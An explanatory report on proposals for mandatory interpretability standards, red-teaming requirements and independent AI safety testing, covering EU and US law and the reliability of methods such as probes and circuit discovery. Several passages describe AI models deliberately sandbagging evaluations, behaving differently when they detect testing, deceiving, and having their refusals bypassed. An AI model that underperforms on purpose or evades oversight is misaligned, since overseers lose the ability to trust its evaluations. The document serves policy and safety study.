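# Mandatory interpretability standards, red-teaming requirements and independent AI safety testing agencies

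## What are interpretability, red-teaming and independent safety testing?

Interpretability standards, red-teaming requirements and independent testing agencies are three proposed ways for governments to check advanced AI models. Interpretability means working out from a model's internals how it produces its outputs. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully or reveal dangerous abilities, so that its faults are found before somebody else exploits them. Independent testing is done by people whom the developer does not control.

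Interpretability and red-teaming are techniques, whereas independent testing refers to who does the testing. An outside tester may use either technique, both or something else. The proposals mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which only a handful of companies can afford to build.

### Why reading the code is not enough

An inspector can find out what ordinary software does by reading its code. A bank's payment program, for example, contains a line, written by a person, that determines what happens when an account is empty. A language model has code too, but it mostly sets out arithmetic. The program turns the input text into numbers, multiplies them by other numbers through many layers, and turns the result into the next word. The model's behavior and the information it can supply depend on those other numbers, called parameters or weights, and a large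 model has billions of them.

A model's weights start out random, and a training program adjusts them. The program compares the model's guess at the next word in a stretch of text with the real one, then changes the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. It repeats this over trillions of words. Later rounds of training make the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that raters prefer. The finished model can discuss chemistry and will refuse certain requests, although no line of code specifies either behavior. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* describes such systems as "black boxes" that people "grow" more than they "build", and whose workings even the developers cannot fully understand.

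Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model would help somebody make a biological weapon. This is a standard example of what US bills call catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of mass death, mass injury or very large damage to which a model materially contributes. The inspector has to find meaningful patterns in the model's weights, or run the model and watch what it does, because the weights are numbers and searching them for the name of a pathogen would turn up nothing.

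### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers look for the patterns by running the model on chosen inputs and recording its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. In the weapon case, they might give the model several hundred questions about dangerous pathogens and several hundred about baker's yeast, then look for a pattern of activity that appears only with the pathogens. If they find one, they can suppress or amplify it and see whether the answers change, which is better evidence than a correlation alone. Sometimes they can trace a circuit, a part of the network that appears to carry out a particular behaviour.

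A reliable method of this kind would give the government information that the model's answers alone do not. It might reveal that the model registers a disguised request as dangerous but answers anyway, or that a model that scores poorly in virology has the knowledge but is withholding it. The Federation of American Scientists' memo compares interpretability to an MRI, an analogy from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The comparison is generous to interpretability, since radiologists have decades of scans from healthy and sick patients to go by. The memo also cites a 2025 company projection that reliable understanding of model internals could take five to ten years.

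Explainability differs from interpretability, though people often use the words interchangeably. It means giving a person an understandable account of a particular output or decision, with or without looking inside the model. A lender who tells a rejected applicant that her debts are too high for her income has explained the decision. A chatbot that refuses a question about a virus will also give a fluent reason if asked. But it generates that reason the same way it generates any other text, and the reason may not match the computation behind the refusal. A law that gave users a right to explanations could therefore leave the model's internals unexamined.

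### Testing the model from outside

Most testing leaves the internals alone: testers supply inputs and study the outputs. Two government bodies have done much to develop these methods.

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government's model-testing body. It began work in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is now part of the Cabinet Office. It tests models before and after release with the developers' consent, but has no legal power to make a company share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026).

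The British institute's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements. The government renamed it in autumn 2026, and its official page is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

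A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, not what it usually does. The least resource-intensive kind is a written exam. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute changed its name in February 2025, describes how such an exam works. Experts in a field write marking guides for a set of questions, the model answers the questions, and a second language model marks the answers. The testers calibrate those marks against human experts' marks. Other evaluations give the model tools and a longer task, such as finding a hidden piece of text in a target computer system.

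DualChem, a chemistry exam that the company Scale AI built with CAISI, shows what such tests can find. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it has 600 questions, many of them ambiguous by design, because the same process can yield a useful material or a harmful one. Scale ran roughly 30 frontier models on it. On this measure of capability, the models were generally right about half the time, and the best reached about 67 per cent. Scale also found that the models usually answered even when they recognised a question as possibly dangerous, and that they did not refuse more often where the risk was high and the benefit low. The company kept the questions out of circulation because models can learn the answers to a widely distributed test.

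Testers run a human uplift study to find out whether a beginner could do something dangerous with a model's help, which the model's good exam mark does not establish. One group attempts a task with the model, another attempts it with existing tools such as internet search, and the testers compare the results. If 5 people out of 50 succeed with search alone and 15 out of 50 succeed with the model, success rises from 10 to 30 per cent, an uplift of 20 percentage points. FedScoop defines uplift against what the person already knows, and by that standard a decent textbook also provides a lot of uplift. UK AISI uses a stricter comparison, with internet search. In weapons studies the task has to be a harmless stand-in, so the testers must also show that success at it is informative about the real task. The method is still unsettled, and NIST's draft guide to evaluating uplift is open for public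 comment until February 2027.

In red-teaming, unlike in an exam, the tester reacts to the answers. A biologist might spend days with the model, changing her story, rephrasing questions it refused and following up any answer that went further than it should have. UK AISI uses two methods. In scenario-based probing, the expert tries to get the model's help with each defined step of, say, a particular crime. In goal-based probing, she starts from a broad aim such as "make a lot of money" and explores how far the model can get. Both methods can test the model's abilities and its safeguards, meaning the training and filters that are supposed to make it refuse harmful requests.

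A model may comply with every request about biological weapons and still be harmless because it knows too little virology, while another may know a great deal but refuse reliably until someone finds a way around its refusals. Exams are good for measuring how much a model knows, and red-teaming is good for finding those ways around refusals. However, red-teaming is expensive and covers fewer subjects than an exam, and UK AISI usually tries each scenario only once.

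For this reason the institute planned to use quick automated tests to decide when to run more intensive ones. The automated tests, with checking and reporting, would take one to two weeks. A worrying result would lead to another week or two of manual work, with some expert red-teaming. Only a large jump in capability or a further alarming finding would justify several weeks of full red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study. The institute acknowledged that if the automated tests miss a danger, nobody will run the more intensive ones. A model may also recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and this may change how it behaves.

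### Who tests, and with what access

A developer can run all of these tests itself. The usual argument for using an outside tester is that a company with a launch date has a reason to prefer favorable results. *Early lessons* argues that someone without a conflict of interest should also have a say in which risks to examine. A fully independent evaluator has no financial stake in the developer and no duty to reach a result the developer wants. A government tester has a further advantage when testing for weapons risks, because a realistic test may depend on sensitive information about who is trying to build such weapons and where they get stuck.

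Independence does not improve the tests themselves. In *Early lessons*, UK AISI considered the science too young for an outside evaluation to certify a system as safe. In late November 2026, it still found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). ABC News contrasts AI with cars, for which the US road-safety regulator runs crash tests with dummies, publishes the data and sets national standards. AI has no system as settled as this. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026, described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

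Outside testers also depend on the access the developer gives them. Black-box testers see only the model's inputs and outputs, as a customer does. White-box testers can also examine its internals, which most interpretability work requires. Some useful forms of access fall between the two. With a copy that has no safeguards, a tester can find out what information about pathogens the model can provide, including what it would normally refuse to give. Testers who are allowed to fine-tune the model (train it further on a chosen subject) can get some idea of what a determined group could get out of it. A statute that promised testers "access" without defining it could leave them with only the public chat interface.

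### Training compute and the choice of models

A legal duty needs a line between the models it covers and the rest. Capability would be the natural place to draw it, but nobody knows a model's capabilities until after testing, and sometimes not even then. Legislators have therefore often used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which they count in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb gives the approximate figure:

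training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the threshold of 10²⁵ that the European Union's AI Act of 2024 set for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", but below the 10²⁶ in California's frontier AI law of 2025.

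Compute is a practical measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, and more compute has tended to produce more capable models. UK AISI used that correlation to help choose which systems to test, but acknowledged that it could miss some risky ones. Better training methods can produce the same ability with less compute. New tools, such as web search, can make a model more useful to a criminal after release without changing the amount of compute used to train it.

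Under an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, the National Security Agency is to use a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. The benchmark should track ability more closely than compute does. But developers cannot work out the result themselves, so they have to ask the government whether a model is likely to qualify, and outsiders cannot check where the threshold is.

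### Five degrees of legal force

Proposals to check AI models also differ in how much they compel. The table puts them in order, from no compulsion to the most.

| Degree of legal force | What the developer must do | In the biological-weapon case |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary practice | Nothing beyond what it chooses | It tests for dangerous biology if it sees fit |
| Duty to disclose | Publish or report what it does | It states whether and how it tested |
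| Duty to test | Carry out tests of a required kind | It has biologists red-team the model |
| Duty to be tested by others | Give an outside body access | Outside biologists run tests of their own |
| Power to block a release | Obey a refusal or an order to stop | A regulator can keep the model off the market |

Voluntary practice includes safety frameworks, the written policies in which developers set out how they assess dangerous capabilities and what they do when they find them. It also includes the June 2026 order, under which the government can vet the most advanced models for up to a month before public release (Fortune, 2026). Companies can still be under pressure to take part, and heise online calls them "voluntold". Voluntary access can also be interrupted. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from UK AISI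 until American agencies had finished their reviews, and the institute waited 17 days to get its access back.

The Federation of American Scientists' memo raises the possibility of requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. If the rule required only disclosure, a company that did no such work could comply by saying so. A duty to test would rule that out, but the developer would still be assessing its own model. Under a duty to be tested by others, the tester might be a government agency or an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess whether a developer controls its risks adequately.

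Even a power to block a model's release does not stop the developer from using it inside the company, whether for months before release or without ever releasing it. A law covers such internal deployment only if it mentions it specifically.

Lawmakers can decide how binding a rule is separately from which technique it covers. A single statute could require red-teaming but only disclosure about interpretability, and give nobody the power to stop a release. In the United States, federal law can also displace state laws on the same matter, which is called pre-emption. A federal statute that required only disclosure could cancel a state's testing requirement if Congress wrote it that way.

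## What would a law requiring interpretability ask of developers?

At its mildest, a law on interpretability could require companies to give people reasons for decisions that affect them, as some laws in the European Union and the United States already do. A stricter law could require developers to publish how they examined a model's internals before release. Amodei proposed a disclosure rule of this kind in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. The strictest law would require developers to prove that they understand a model's internals before offering it, and the clearest version of this is a short sketch for a British law.

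### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

The EU's AI Act applies its explanation duties to high-risk systems, which it defines by use rather than capability. A system is high-risk if it does one of the jobs listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applicants or assessing credit, or if it is a safety component in a product covered by Annex I, such as a medical device or a lift. Building a frontier model does not by itself trigger these duties, but the Act separately requires adversarial testing of the most capable models.

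Article 13 benefits deployers, the Act's term for organizations that use a system in their work, such as banks or employers. The provider, which develops the system, must make it "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", in the consolidated wording on the European Commission's *Article 13* page. The instructions must give the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances in which it may endanger people. They must also describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities for explaining its output. That qualifier apparently lets a provider omit the description if its system has no such capabilities, but the provider must still meet the general transparency duty.

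A provider's technical documentation for the authorities must contain "at least" the items on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page. Point 2 of the annex covers the system's general logic, the key design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is meant to optimise, and "the relevance of the different parameters". The last item comes closer to a model's internals than anything else in these provisions. A one-page table would satisfy it for a credit scorecard with a dozen parameters, but nobody can state the relevance of each of the billions of parameters in a language model. A company might therefore read "parameters" loosely, as the main design settings, and describe those in a paragraph.

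The Act does not settle which reading is right. Technical standards are supposed to supply that detail, but they are late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, cites the delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The amendment also lets more companies use a simplified form of the documentation. It is now open to firms with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

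Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan on the basis of such a system's output. If the refusal has legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she considers that it harms her fundamental rights, she can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the decision's main elements (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*). The bank, not the developer, must provide the explanation. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must be good enough for people to challenge the decision. On that view, a letter stating that "an automated system contributed to your assessment" would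 not be enough.

| Provision | Who owes what | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | The provider owes the deployer a transparent system and instructions | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
| Annex IV, point 2 | The provider owes the authorities a description of the design | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
| Article 86 | The deployer owes the affected person an explanation | Apparently 2 August 2026; Annex III uses only |

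The date for Article 86 is the least certain of these. The amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so it still appears to apply from the Act's general starting date. However, Section 1 contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the rules for credit assessment were among those postponed. A bank that received a request for an explanation in autumn 2026 could therefore argue that its system was not yet legally high-risk. Even if the bank lost that argument, its supplier would not have to give it Article 13 instructions until December 2027, so the bank might have little to put in the explanation.

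American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused applicant to the specific, principal reasons. The lender cannot tell her only that she fell short of the qualifying score, and the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. But the official commentary allows more than one method of choosing the reasons, and different methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

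Imagine a lender that gives points for income and credit history and approves anyone with 310 or more. An applicant scores 250.

| | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of those who only just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 100 | 120 | 145 |
| Credit history | 150 | 185 | 170 |

Compared with all applicants, the applicant is 20 points short on income and 35 short on credit history, so credit history is the main reason for her refusal. Compared with those who only just passed, she is 45 short on income and 20 short on credit history, so income is the main reason. The commentary allows both comparisons. More complicated models have the same problem. TIME reported in June 2023 that tools for explaining loan refusals often contradict each other, with one attributing a refusal to the applicant's credit rating and another to her income.

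A lender can produce explanations of this kind without examining the model's inner workings. It can change one entry in an application at a time, see how the score changes, and derive its reasons from that. ICO's *Task 3*, guidance from the British data protection regulator, allows for organizations choosing a "black box" model and adding separate tools to explain it. The applicant learns which facts counted against her but not how the model combined them, and the commentary on Regulation B does not require the lender to say how or why a factor counted. Even with a perfect explanation of her refusal, a government would not know whether the same model could help someone grow a pathogen.

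Amodei describes the inability to see inside a model as a legal barrier to using it for mortgage decisions. That overstates what the law demands for a scorecard, or any other model with a fixed list of inputs. It is more accurate for a language model that reads a whole application file, because there are no factor scores to compare and the model's own explanation may be wrong. TIME describes an experiment in which researchers from New York University and the AI companies Cohere and Anthropic told two language models that a Christian and a Muslim had both fled the scene of a bombing, then asked who had probably planted the bomb. The models tended to name the Muslim, when the right answer was "unknown", and their explanations did not mention social bias. A lender that passed on such an explanation could unknowingly give an inaccurate reason.

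Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader in the US Senate, wanted to extend the duty to explain well beyond credit. His SAFE Innovation Framework of June 2023 called for people to be able to ask why an AI system had chosen one answer over another, for example in a decision about bail. Schumer called explainability "one of the thorniest and most technically complicated issues we face", and his plan gave little detail on how a rule would work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought Congress should demand explainable systems and let developers choose the tools. Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's nonprofit research lab, expected a broad rule either to stifle innovation or to go unenforced. Her worry is reasonable, because a legislature can require explanations without knowing how to produce them, but inspectors would need an independent way to tell true explanations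 from merely plausible ones.

The EU's 2026 amendment lets the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". The office can also appoint outside experts to help. The power covers the systems that the office supervises directly, including many whose makers also built the underlying general-purpose model. It could help the office when a company knows how its system works but will not say, but not when the company itself lacks that understanding.

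### Reporting how the developer examined the model

Amodei proposed requiring companies to disclose their safety and security practices, "including how they're using interpretability to test models before release". Companies could then learn from each other, and outsiders could see which were behaving more responsibly. Anthropic had already suggested transparency about safety practices as a direction for Californian law. Amodei opposed mandating the tests themselves, at least at that stage, because it was unclear what a law should require companies to do.

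One exercise in his essay suggests what a company might report. Anthropic had one team plant a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and asked other teams to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some of them using interpretability tools. A useful disclosure would give the number of teams, how many found the flaw, and how well the teams without the tools did. If four out of five teams succeeded in each group, the tools added little. A company that reported only that "teams using interpretability successfully identified the problem" would be telling the truth but omitting the most important information, which is how the teams without the tools did.

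A statute would have to specify what developers must disclose. At a minimum, they would need to state which version of the model the researchers examined, since training often continues after early tests. They would also need to report what the researchers were looking for, what they failed to find, and whether any result changed the decision to release the model. Without these requirements, a company could comply by writing only that it "applies interpretability techniques throughout development."

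Even full disclosures would be hard to compare. One company might report 30 million features (patterns of activity that correspond to recognizable concepts), and another might report 200 circuits traced by hand. Nobody could tell from those figures which company understood its model better. Amodei hoped that disclosure would start a "race to the top", but that would require readers to be able to tell which company is ahead.

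Companies also should not publish everything about their models. If researchers find the pattern of activity that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, anyone with a copy of the weights could use a precise description of it to switch the refusals off. Full publication could also reveal trade secrets. A disclosure rule would probably need to require a full report for the government and a redacted one for the public.

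Fourteen months after the essay, Amodei's company published a much more detailed set of proposals, the *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), but none of its developer obligations mentions interpretability. Developers would have to publish a safety framework, a risk report at least every six months and, when they release a substantially more capable model, a "system card" summarizing test methods and results. A company that had studied its model's internals might describe that work under test methods, but it would not have to.

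One of Anthropic's requirements is that outsiders should be able to follow most of the reasoning behind a risk assessment from public information. This could make some of the interpretability evidence public anyway. If a developer argued that its model was safe because researchers had examined its internal workings and found no sign of deception, it would have to publish most of the basis for that claim. The duty would fall only on companies that chose to rely on such evidence, which is perhaps appropriate while the methods are immature.

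### Passing an interpretability standard before release

The strictest duty would keep a model off the market until its developer could show an adequate understanding of how it works. The most explicit proposal of this kind is an unsigned outline, less than two pages long, for a British "Interpretability Readiness Level" certificate. It describes a project to design the law, so it contains no statutory wording and does not define any readiness levels.

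The outline starts from the fact that people in Britain can use overseas AI services that meet no British safety standard. It identifies interpretability as the main gap, because dangerous abilities or deception may go unnoticed without it. Under the plan, a short Act of Parliament would create a "gate" barring any system above a high-risk threshold from being offered to British users without a certificate. Ministers would fill in the details through secondary legislation.

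The threshold would be 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as the EU's for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Developers would have to provide further evidence for systems that start tasks on their own, modify themselves, launch or direct other agents, or carry goals from one task to the next.

If a developer used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model that could work on a project for days and launch copies of itself to help, the model would be well within the certificate's scope. The developer would have to satisfy five elements.

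The "risk-relevant coverage" element requires causal control over the model's high-risk components. Suppose a developer's researchers find 1,200 features connected with dangerous pathogens, and suppressing all of them lowers the model's score on a written biology exam from 70 to 12 per cent. This is good evidence that the features matter, but an examiner still has to decide whether 12 per cent is low enough, and whether the remaining correct answers come from harmless textbook knowledge or from a second route to the same ability that the researchers missed.

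A developer cannot reliably report what share of a model it has interpreted, because nobody knows how many features the model contains. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024, and that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If the total were a billion, Anthropic would have found about 3 per cent. Even an accurate percentage would be a poor guide to safety, because it would count a feature for poetry the same as one for nerve agents.

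Coverage must also include the "agency/recursion subsystems", but it is not clear that a model has any. Much of what turns a language model into an agent is ordinary software around it, which an inspector can read. This software feeds the model's output back in as new input, runs the commands the model writes, and starts another copy on request. Researchers don't yet know whether the weights contain a separate part responsible for taking the initiative, and requiring control over such a part for certification would mean assuming that it exists.

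The deception checks include "sandbag detection", a search for signs that the model is deliberately doing badly. One way to run it is to change what the model believes about the consequences. Suppose the model gets 52 out of 100 virology questions right after a warning that a high score will delay its release, and 58 out of another 100 without the warning. The standard error of the difference is

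√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.07

or about seven percentage points, so a gap of six could easily be chance. With 10,000 questions in each group the standard error would fall to about 0.7 points, and the same gap would be strong evidence that the warning made a difference. The outline sets neither a sample size nor a gap that would count as a failure. It also lists "oversight transformations" and "irrelevant-task canaries" without defining them. They presumably mean changing the signs that somebody is watching, and slipping in unrelated tasks on which performance should stay the same.

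For the robustness element, the developer has to show how the model behaves on inputs unlike those it met in training. Such inputs can differ in unlimited ways, so somebody has to choose which differences to test. Somebody also has to decide whether a model passes if, for example, it refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests in English and 91 per cent in Welsh. The anti-gaming element is better established. It calls for withheld tests that change over time, small alterations to the questions and several separate red teams. Testers already use some of these measures. Scale, for example, kept the DualChem questions private.

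These last three elements mostly test behavior, so a developer could pass them all while knowing very little about what happens inside its model. Only coverage requires an understanding of the internals, and it is also the element with the least agreement on how to measure success.

The remaining element, access, gives examiners a read-only view of the parameters in a secure enclave, an isolated computing environment from which they cannot take copies. This would protect the developer's most valuable asset, but it may not be enough to check a claim of causal control, because examiners have to run the model and suppress features to do that. They can do so without altering the stored parameters, so read-only access would still allow these tests if "read-only" refers to the stored parameters alone. The secondary legislation would have to define the term this way, because a developer could otherwise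 insist that the law allowed examiners only to view the parameters.

The certifying body would refuse a certificate if the evidence was incomplete, unreliable or open to gaming. Read strictly, this would exclude every current frontier model, since nobody has complete evidence about any model's internals. On the strict reading, Amodei's 2025 projection that reliable interpretability would take five to ten years would put the first certificates between 2030 and 2035. A lenient reading would let the certifying body pass whatever developers could currently manage, so the certificate would mean less than its name suggests. The outline puts the burden of proof on the developer, which makes sense if one thinks the danger is great and the ignorance real. But applicants could not find out beforehand what would count as proof, and they should be able to.

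A developer that failed could either block British users by location or downgrade the system until it fell below the threshold. Removing the imaginary model's agent features would not take it below a threshold based on compute, because it would still have been trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer would probably have to offer an older or smaller model.

Because many providers are overseas, enforcement would go through intermediaries. Orders could require app stores, payment companies, search engines and marketplaces for AI services to stop dealing with an uncertified system. As a last resort, internet providers would have to block it. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 already provides for service-restriction and access-restriction orders, so similar orders for AI are plausible. To address expected complaints about more internet restrictions, the outline includes promises of a narrow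 scope, no powers over lawful content and a review after three years. The orders would be much less effective against a model whose weights are free to download, since a user who has a copy doesn't need an app store. They also wouldn't cover internal deployment, because the certification requirement applies only to systems offered to British users.

### What the main 2026 proposals require

Other proposals tie a model's release to its abilities or risks, without separately testing whether anyone understands it. ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill*, another British draft, would let ministers specify "precursor" skills for artificial superintelligence and require them to list automated AI research as a goal that brings such systems closer. Anthropic's framework would give governments the option to block a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with its safeguards in place.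 An agency could also act if the developer had skipped a required evaluation or given the evaluator too little access, but not solely because the model's internals were not understood. Amodei expected something like a brain scan to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and releases its most capable models, but he was describing company practice.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would not require developers to interpret a model's internals or to explain its outputs, which Schumer had wanted. However, the largest developers would have to give licensed assessors the "systems" and other information reasonably necessary for their work. Each assessor would propose its own methods for the government's approval, and could lose its license if advances in technology made those methods obsolete. If interpretability became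 reliable, assessors might therefore have to adopt it without a new vote in Congress. Until then, an assessor that wanted to examine the weights would have to persuade the developer that they were reasonably necessary for its work, and report any material limit on its access.

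## Are interpretability methods reliable enough to be required by law?

Assessors under the FRONTIER Act might one day have to use interpretability methods, if the methods became reliable. Current methods can find some flaws in some models, but they cannot show that a model has no dangerous flaw. Two competent analysts can also examine the same model with the same tool and reach different conclusions about how it works.

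A regulator needs more from a method than a researcher does. Different inspectors using it should reach the same conclusion about the same model. They should be able to say how much of the model they have examined, how often the method misses a fault and how often it raises a false alarm. The method also has to keep working once developers know their models must pass it.

### How the methods produce evidence

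The simplest method is the probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. To build one for deception, researchers might collect 1,000 honest statements by the model and 1,000 that it made under instructions to lie. They record the activations at one layer for each statement, which gives a list of several thousand numbers, a. Then they choose weights w and a constant b so that the score

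p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

comes out close to 1 for the lies and close to 0 for the honest statements. Finally, they try the probe on statements that played no part in the fitting.

Probes take little compute, and a company can run them while customers use the model. But a good score shows only that the activations differ between the lies and the honest statements in the sample. If the lies happened to be longer, the probe may have learned to detect length. UK AISI's *Interpretability*, a research agenda, lists a subtler version of this problem as unsolved. Researchers looking for what a model represents as true may instead find its representation of what the user believes.

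A probe can also find only what its makers thought to look for. Feature extraction starts without a list of suspects. Researchers first hoped to read a model neuron by neuron (a neuron is one of the small units that produce the activations), but many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network fits in more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to undo this. It converts the activations into a much longer list of features, f, nearly all of them zero for any given input, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. Training minimises

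‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

where â is the rebuilt version. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. The researchers set λ, which decides how much each matters.

Researchers, or another AI model, then read the texts that make each feature fire and give it a name. They can test the name by turning the feature up. When Anthropic did this with a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, as Amodei recounts, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. A name can still be misleading. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) warns of "absorption", in which a feature fails to fire on some examples of its own concept because another feature fires on them instead. An inspector who relied on a "pathogen" feature could therefore miss some pathogens.

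Circuit discovery goes further and tries to find the parts of the model that produce a behavior. A standard exercise uses the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which a competent model completes with "Mary". Researchers run the model on this clean sentence and save the activations. They then run it on a corrupted sentence, in which Mary gives the drink and the right answer is "John". Next they run the corrupted sentence again, but with one component's activation replaced by the saved one from the clean run. The effect of component k is

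Δ(k) = F(corrupted run with k restored) − F(corrupted run)

where F might be the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". If F is −3 in the corrupted run and +1 with the component restored, Δ is 4, which suggests that the component matters. Researchers repeat this for every component, or use a faster approximation, and keep the connections with the largest effects as the circuit. They should then check that the circuit reproduces the behavior by itself and that it gets worse if they remove any part.

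This is better evidence than a probe gives, because the researchers intervened and saw the output change. But they had to decide how to corrupt the sentence, how to define F and how many connections to keep. Lan and colleagues note that a badly chosen corruption can push the model into states it would never reach in normal use, and that switching from raw scores to probabilities can change which components look important.

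### Would two inspectors agree?

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much these decisions matter when a company has to file the result. The EU's AI Act requires companies to document the general logic of a high-risk system, and a circuit is an obvious thing to include, but the filing is of little use if a second analyst would have filed something incompatible.

Mahale studied the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and varied seven choices: the discovery method, the way of disabling components, the kind of corrupted sentence, the score, the size cut-off, the wording of the prompts and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, so a competent analyst could have defended any of them. There were 18,480 combinations. One of the seven discovery methods crashed every time, which left 15,840, and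 in just over half of those no circuit passed the cut-off. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit.

A fixed program turned each circuit into the kind of short statement a company might file, such as "the behavior sits mainly in early layers and involves many components." Two analyses picked at random led to different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1 per cent of the analyses, placed the behavior in early layers, while the second most common, from 28.5 per cent, placed it in late layers.

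| What Mahale held constant or simplified | Pairs of analyses with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| The score, the most influential of the seven choices | 59.4% |
| The statement, cut to the simplest version for an affected person, with two possible answers | 39.5% |
| The circuit's size, which the statement also left out | 27.1% |

The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their combined connections. Their answers also differed. Two circuits typically agreed on about 60 per cent of the test sentences, hardly more than chance would produce for circuits with those success rates.

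Under the filing rule Mahale proposes, a company would list every defensible combination of settings, run them all and report what share of the results supported its statement. The authority would accept the statement only if that share reached 80, 90 or 95 per cent, depending on how much disagreement it tolerated. The GPT-2 evidence reached 41 per cent, below all three thresholds. Mahale concludes that circuit evidence "does not meet the standard that filing it presumes", but does not conclude that interpretability is worthless.

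The figure of 73.2 per cent overstates the disagreement. Many statements differed because one analysis kept ten connections and another kept 10,000. When the circuits were the same size and the statements left size out, 27.1 per cent of pairs disagreed, compared with 38.2 per cent for circuits drawn at random, so the method does detect something real. Pointing to early layers also doesn't always contradict pointing to late ones, since a mechanism can start in one and finish in the other. Still, more than one pair in four disagreed about where in the model the behavior mostly happens, which is a high rate for a legal document.

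Results from one small model on one task cannot show how well the methods would work on a frontier model. Mahale plans to repeat the study on a second small model, Pythia-160m, and does not predict whether the methods would work better or worse on larger models.

A regulator could remove most of the disagreement by prescribing all seven choices. Every inspector would then file nearly the same statement, but that statement could still be wrong.

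Contradictory explanations have also got through peer review. Lan and colleagues describe two published papers that disagreed about the mechanism behind the same behavior. A third paper later showed that each was partly right, but that their experiments were too different to compare. Lan and colleagues want researchers to post replications, criticisms and negative results on a shared platform, and to develop auditing guidelines from the results. Some rules are already obvious, such as running the method on a randomised model to check that the convincing explanation disappears. But the group warns that nobody should adopt or trust such an auditing system before it has been tried in practice. A legislature that required interpretability now would be relying on auditing rules that the field has not yet written.

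### Can anyone show that a danger is absent?

Even if inspectors agreed on what they found, a decision to allow a release would depend mainly on what they did not find. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) mainly urge researchers to judge their work by the decisions it improves, but a short passage on regulation identifies verification as a central challenge. They describe the
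problem of credibly claiming that a model contains no dangerous mechanisms as "currently largely unsolved", even for models with public weights.

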